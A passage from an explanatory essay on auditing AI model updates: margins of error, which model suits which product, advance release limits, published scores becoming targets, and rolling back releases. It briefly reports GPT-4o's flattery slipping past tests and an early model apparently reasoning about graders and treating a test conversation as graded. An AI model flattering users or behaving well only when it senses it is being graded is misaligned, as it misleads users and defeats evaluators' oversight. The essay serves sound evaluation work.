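Testing seven measures also makes at least one false alarm more likely. A standard precaution is to widen every margin of error, here by about 37%. The changes in pass@1, raw win rate and distinct answers are still clear with the wider margins, but the falls in pass@64 and expert preference are not. The developer could ask experts to judge a fresh set of 600 pairs. If the true preference is 43%, that test would have a more than 90% chance of detecting the decline.

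If the developer wants the model for a coding assistant that answers each request once, it should release the new model, which gets 8 more problems right in every 100. Experts' views on fiction and the number of different stories don't matter for this use. But if the product generates 64 programs and uses tests to pick one that works, pass@64 is the relevant measure, and the previous model is probably better.

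For a tool that helps novelists find ideas, the developer should keep the previous model for now. The new one gives 27% fewer distinct good answers, and experts seem to like its writing less. Its higher raw win rate is weak evidence in its favor, since most of the lead disappears after correcting for length. Steerability has not clearly fallen, so the new model may give a narrower range of answers by default without having lost much ability. The developer could try asking it for several ideas at once, then measure distinct answers and expert preference again.

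A general assistant has both kinds of user, and the table doesn't show how many coding points would make up for one lost story idea. The developer has to decide that. It can avoid part of the choice by sending creative requests to the previous model, but then it has to run two models.

The GPT-4o update might have passed most of this audit. Users liked it, and its flattery would not necessarily have lowered mathematics scores or made stories more alike. Only the expert comparison would have had much chance of suggesting a problem, so a real audit should also test directly for flattery and other known faults.

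### Limits set in advance or judgement at the end

Before testing, a lab can decide how large a loss it will accept. Setting the limit early makes people less likely to explain away bad results under the pressure of a launch date. OpenAI and Anthropic already set thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons.

The wording of a limit matters as much as the number in it. If the rule is to block any model with a statistically significant loss of steerability, the new model passes, because its measured loss of 2 points is within the margin of error. If the rule instead requires evidence that the loss is no more than 5 points, the model fails, because the true loss could be as large as 6.8 points. The first rule gives developers a reason to test less, since a smaller test has a wider margin of error and finds fewer significant losses. The second requires them to test enough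 to show that the model is acceptable, which in this case would take a little over 500 steerability tests instead of 200.

Limits work only for faults that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI couldn't have set a limit on flattery for GPT-4o without a flattery test, and it had only the testers' vague unease. Relying on judgement didn't work either, because the people deciding trusted users' approval more than that unease. A sensible compromise is to set limits for known faults and agree in advance on what happens when expert testers object. For example, their objection could delay the release until somebody has identified what is bothering them and tested for it. OpenAI's promise to block releases on qualitative evidence is a step towards this, though its 2025 account does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

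Expert judgement also takes time. If an expert needs 10 minutes per pair and charges $100 an hour (invented figures again), the 300 comparisons in the audit take 50 hours and cost $5,000. Matching the LLM judge's margin of 2.2 points would take about 2,000 comparisons, or 333 hours and $33,000. A large lab can easily afford that once, but not for each of the many small adjustments that go into an update. It makes sense to screen the adjustments with an LLM judge and save the experts for the combined model, which is also where the GPT-4o problem appeared.

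### When a published measure becomes a target

If labs published a variety score, they would compete on it and some would train for it, making the score weaker evidence of real variety. Labs can also train for the corrections applied to a score. OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench adds about 3 points for every 500 characters an answer is under 2,000, so a model could score higher by leaving out advice that earns fewer points than the shorter length adds.

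Some evidence suggests that models already learn to write for graders. Anthropic found that early in Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about how a grader would mark its work in most of the longer coding sessions, even though the prompts didn't mention a grader. In a simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, an early version behaved well, but Anthropic's readings of its internal activity suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. Good results on such a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

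Labs can publish results without the prompts and replace the prompts regularly. They can also write new tests after training ends, as OpenAI did for some of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. These steps don't help much if developers keep choosing between candidate models by their scores on the same measure, because repeated selection fits models to that measure as training does, but more slowly.

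### The case for releasing anyway

Blocking a release also has drawbacks. In the worked audit, people who use the model for mathematics or code would get 8 fewer correct answers in every 100 while the release is delayed. Most people who ask for a story would not notice a loss of variety, so it seems hard to justify withholding a benefit that users would notice.

Strict rules also block some good models by chance. If a significant decline on any one of seven independent measures blocks a release, a model that is no worse on any of them will still fail about 16% of the time.

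A lab can also reverse a release. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and it argues that real-world use reveals subtle changes in tone and style that tests miss. It also pointed out that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. A lab could release the new model, keep the old one available and watch what happens.

This argument is strongest for faults that users complain about. Flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI recognised it within two days, although users in its A/B test had seemed to like the model. Narrowing might never produce complaints, so a lab that relied on feedback would have no reason to restore the old model.

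A loss of variety alone is therefore a good reason to block a model meant for generating ideas, but not to block a coding model. Releasing a general assistant that has lost variety is defensible if the lab publishes the loss, keeps the previous version available and continues to measure variety after the release.
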